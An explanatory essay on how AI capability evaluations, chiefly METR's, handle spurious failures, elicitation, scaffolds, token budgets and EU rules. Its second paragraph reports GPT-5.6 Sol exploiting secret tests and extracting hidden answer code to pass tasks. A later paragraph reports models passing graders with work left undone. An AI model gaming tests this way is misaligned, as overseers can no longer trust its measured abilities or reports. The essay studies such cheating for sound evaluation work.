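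So the method deliberately leans towards higher scores. This is defensible when the goal is to catch dangerous models, because an underestimate could lead to the release of one. After an overestimate, METR usually recommends pausing to run a more thorough evaluation, which costs less than immediately taking expensive precautions. But for tracking progress or comparing models, an inflated score is as misleading as one that is too low.

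Cheating makes spurious successes especially hard to handle. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally scores such runs as failures, which gave the 11.3-hour horizon mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several informative long tasks.

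A run in which the agent cheated, like a run with an incomplete prompt, does not show whether the agent could have done the task properly. Scoring the cheating as a failure may understate the model's ability, while scoring it as a success may overstate it. Rerunning the tasks with clearer instructions might help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. METR was right to publish all three figures. Evaluators could do the same for spurious failures by publishing the uncorrected score, the score with full credit, and the number of runs they corrected with each remedy.

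### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a similar duty to look for fixable failures. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers elicitation.

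The duty to minimise under-elicitation comes from that chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, and must at least match both the elicitation abilities of potential misusers and the tools and scaffolds that users are expected to have. The amount of work therefore depends on the threat, so if a plausible attacker could train away the model's refusals, the developer has to test what the model can do without them. The standard in METR's protocol is instead whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score.

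The Code comes closest to METR's concept in a passage about resources. Signatories must give evaluation teams enough engineering support to inspect the results and fix bugs or refusals that could make a model seem less capable than it is. They must also provide enough computing power for reruns, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, which could prevent many refusals. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

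The Code has no equivalent of METR's three categories or stopping rule, and it lets developers decide whether to rerun a broken test or credit the model with a success. It requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation but doesn't specify a figure. Signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office how they elicited the model and scored the tests, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more, and it may often need to. If a bug ruins one run in ten, five random transcripts have a 59% chance of including none of the affected runs.

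## How much spurious failures lower measured capability

The size of the error depends heavily on the agent and the test. Broken graders and badly matched scaffolds have lowered some agents' scores by tens of percentage points. Replacing one working scaffold with another made little difference in METR's recent tests. METR's estimates from 2024 suggest that around a third of an agent's failures may have had easy fixes.

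### METR's 2024 study of elicitation

In an early experiment, METR measured how much elicitation of all kinds improves an agent. It built a series of agents from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that required web browsing. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens.

The weakest agent used GPT-4 before post-training, the stage in which OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. In a basic scaffold, with a worked example in its prompt, it succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The post-trained June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size.

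METR then tried to improve the agent further. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to score possible actions. At each step the agent generated eight actions and took the highest-scoring one. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Each figure has a margin of error of six percentage points, so if the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

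METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction following and basic agency before testing it. It concluded more tentatively that, once a developer has done this competently, dramatic further gains are not easy to achieve.

These results measure the effect of elicitation in general. The study compared overall success rates without sorting failed runs by cause, so neither gain is an estimate of the effect of spurious failures. Post-training probably prevents spurious failures in which a model ignores the format of its tools, but it may also make the model better at the work. A reward model helps an agent choose better actions even in runs without spurious failures. The smaller gain is more relevant to evaluations today, because evaluators normally start with a post-trained model.

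The study's clearest example of a spurious failure came when METR tried to use other people's agents for comparison. A public implementation of ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. Even then, it and another public agent, AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. METR took this as a sign that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

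The measured gains could be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It also included some groups of tasks only after an earlier agent had succeeded on at least one task in the group, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. The gains could also be too low, because METR had no direct access to the models' weights and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, and easy improvements could be larger there because OpenAI may have done less to optimise its models for dangerous tasks.

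### The dispute over o1

Later in 2024, METR began to estimate what share of an agent's failures had easy fixes. It estimated about 30% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that METR tested an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and judged around 70% of its failures to be likely spurious.

METR first tested o1 in a simple scaffold, where it performed about as well as humans given slightly under an hour per task and worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR then adapted the scaffold to o1, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step. With the adapted scaffold, o1 matched humans given two hours per task and outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was still using the simple scaffold, so these results don't show which model was more capable. But an evaluator who had stopped after the first test would have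 matched o1 to humans with about half as much time.

The 70% estimate applies to the failures that remained after this work. Some of these involved incorrect use of the available tools, and METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. For these and other reasons, METR did not consider the two-hour result a good upper bound.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that o1's testers had failed to bring out what it could do. He reasoned that if 70% of its failures were spurious, removing even some of them would greatly improve its performance, and that problems with tool formats should be very easy to fix. A METR evaluator replied that METR's criteria for "spurious" were broad and covered many problems that small changes to the scaffold probably would not solve. In experiments with earlier models, about half of the problems METR called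 spurious had been easy to fix. The evaluator broadly agreed, though, that tests could systematically underestimate new models.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how small a fix must be for a failure to count as spurious. METR's guidelines require a relatively small fix, and many of the failures in the 70% may not meet that condition. If half of them met it, about 35% of o1's failures would have had easy fixes, which is close to the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the evaluator's figure of one half came from other models.

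The corrected score can depend greatly on how evaluators define a spurious failure. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and evaluators call 70% of its 60 failures spurious. If they count all 42 as successes, the score rises to 82. If only 21 are easy to fix, fixing them can raise the score to at most 61, or to about 50 if half of the repaired runs then fail for another reason.

The narrower definition is better for correcting a score, because the evaluator can demonstrate most of the fixes. The broader count is still useful as a warning, because a developer that knows how it trained the model and has months to work could remove failures that an outside team could not fix in a short evaluation.

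OpenAI's own tests of o1 had a similar problem. With 12 attempts per task, o1 solved 13% of college-level capture-the-flag tasks, while its predecessor o1-preview had solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the drop largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. If so, the lower score was poor evidence that o1 knew less about hacking. Correcting the score might not have changed o1's low risk rating in cybersecurity, however, because o1-preview received the same rating with its higher score.

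OpenAI said readers should treat its results as a lower bound on potential risks. In January 2025, METR concluded that capability tests before release were not enough alone to manage the risk.

### Faults in benchmarks

Comparing scores before and after a fault is fixed measures its effect more directly than a reviewer's estimate of how many failures were fixable. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, relied on selectors, the labels a program uses to find parts of a web page. Some selectors stopped working when websites changed, which lowered scores on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Transluce found that packages were missing from a cybersecurity benchmark, which had a smaller effect of about 10%.

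The best example is Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a paper-reproduction benchmark. The model scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After corrections to the grading, it reached 95%. One of the faults Anthropic described was that the grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer began 96.124991.

The 17 points gained from the grading corrections had clearly been lost to spurious failures, since the agent had already done the work. They made up most of the 22 points that this strong agent was still missing in Claude Code. The 36 points gained from the change of scaffold are harder to classify, because some of the failures in the old scaffold may have come from bugs, but Claude Code may also have helped the model organise its work.

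These cases probably overstate the typical error, because people are more likely to investigate and publicise faults that change a score a lot. But they show that the error can be large on a well-known benchmark.

Evaluators can prevent some of these errors in how they design the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, OpenAI used 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked for unclear instructions and unfair grading. It also gave each model five tries at producing a usable code change and averaged the results over only the tries that produced one, so a single empty answer did not count against the model.

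Graders also sometimes pass runs that should fail. In some of OpenAI's own tests, o1 and related models occasionally passed the automatic grader, but staff who read the runs found that the agents had left major parts of the work undone. In one task, agents had to set up a server for a particular language model, and some used an easier model instead. OpenAI did not count these runs as successes. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

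This generous grading does not necessarily offset spurious failures. Code that a maintainer would reject may also still work well enough for someone who wants to misuse it.

### Comparisons of scaffolds

The jump from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench suggests that evaluators could badly underrate a model if they ignore the developer's own scaffold. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes this criticism of METR's time horizons. It attributes much of the improvement in coding agents between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, and objects that METR does not test them.

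In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR published a comparison of scaffolds that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe on the same suite. Triframe is more complicated than ReAct: one copy of the model gives strategic advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

Neither specialised scaffold was significantly better. To allow for chance, Jurkovic recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was if anything somewhat worse. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials, including one of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025.

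Jurkovic looked for spurious failures by reading runs on tasks where the specialised scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, had done much worse than METR's. Some of the low scores came from a fault in the scoring code, which rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks, and Jurkovic re-scored those runs. This search would tend to favour Claude Code and Codex, so the finding that they still did not outperform METR's scaffolds is more convincing.

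GPT-5 in Codex still often ended its work by offering to do more, even though there was no user to respond. Jurkovic thought that prompting the agents not to give up early might bring moderate gains, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might do much better in it, though it probably wouldn't more than double the time horizon.

Switching to Claude Code probably made a larger difference on CORE-Bench because the benchmark's standard scaffold seems to have suited Opus 4.5 badly, while METR's scaffolds already worked well with these models. Even among METR's scaffolds, the better choice may depend on the model, since METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

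METR's comparison also does not rule out that Claude Code and Codex matter in ordinary use, where people usually check and redirect the agent as it works. The agents in METR's tests work alone, so the improvement that programmers noticed in late 2025 could be real without appearing in METR's results. However, Opus 4.5 came out at about the same time as a major update to Claude Code, so critics cannot easily use everyday experience to separate the effects of the two.

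### Token budgets

An agent may also fail because the evaluator stopped it too early. In its 2024 study, METR set a limit of 500,000 tokens, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that limit, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference.

By 2026 token budgets were much larger. Jurkovic gave Opus 4.5 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 16 million. To check whether this was enough, Jurkovic plotted each agent's score at different token cutoffs, counting any run unfinished at the cutoff as a failure. A sudden rise near the full budget could mean that agents were hurrying to submit before they ran out. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not level off clearly, so Jurkovic repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

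Repeating the test was worthwhile because a curve from the original runs can't show what an agent would do with a larger budget. Jurkovic's agents could see how many tokens they had left, so a larger budget might also have changed how they planned their work.

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found in 2026 that raising the budget from ten million to 100 million tokens improved agents' performance in simulated attacks on computer networks by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Such an attack can involve dozens of steps, and an agent with more tokens can keep exploring after a dead end. Many of METR's tasks are shorter. Evaluators therefore have to check the budget separately for each kind of test, especially for long tasks in which persistence helps.

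### METR's practice in 2025 and 2026

METR now combines its corrections with other checks. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Such a checklist can help when METR lacks information about how a model was trained, as it did with OpenAI's o1. But the checklist's value depends on whether the developer is honest and understands the model's weaknesses.

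In January 2026, METR (2026) changed both its task suite and the software that runs its evaluations, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones. This is some evidence that bugs in the old software had not seriously distorted the results, since different software would be unlikely to have the same bugs. It is weaker evidence about faults in the tasks, and the intervals were often wide enough to hide a substantial error. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis that had also affected the measurements. No review of transcripts would have found this mistake.

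METR routinely chooses among several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, before the main test. After the runs, staff check whether the agent had enough tokens. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that researchers have improved the automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

Even with these checks, reviewers may have missed some faults, and METR's results are consistent with that. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance on every run, it would fail all six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. So something about particular tasks makes GPT-5 fail them consistently. It may lack a skill that they require, but a broken task would produce the same pattern.

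METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since relied more on other evidence. In November, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. It based this mainly on strong performance in one exercise, a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain. A fault in the main exercise could change the evaluator's whole impression of a model, whereas the same fault in one task of a hundred-task suite has little effect on the overall score.
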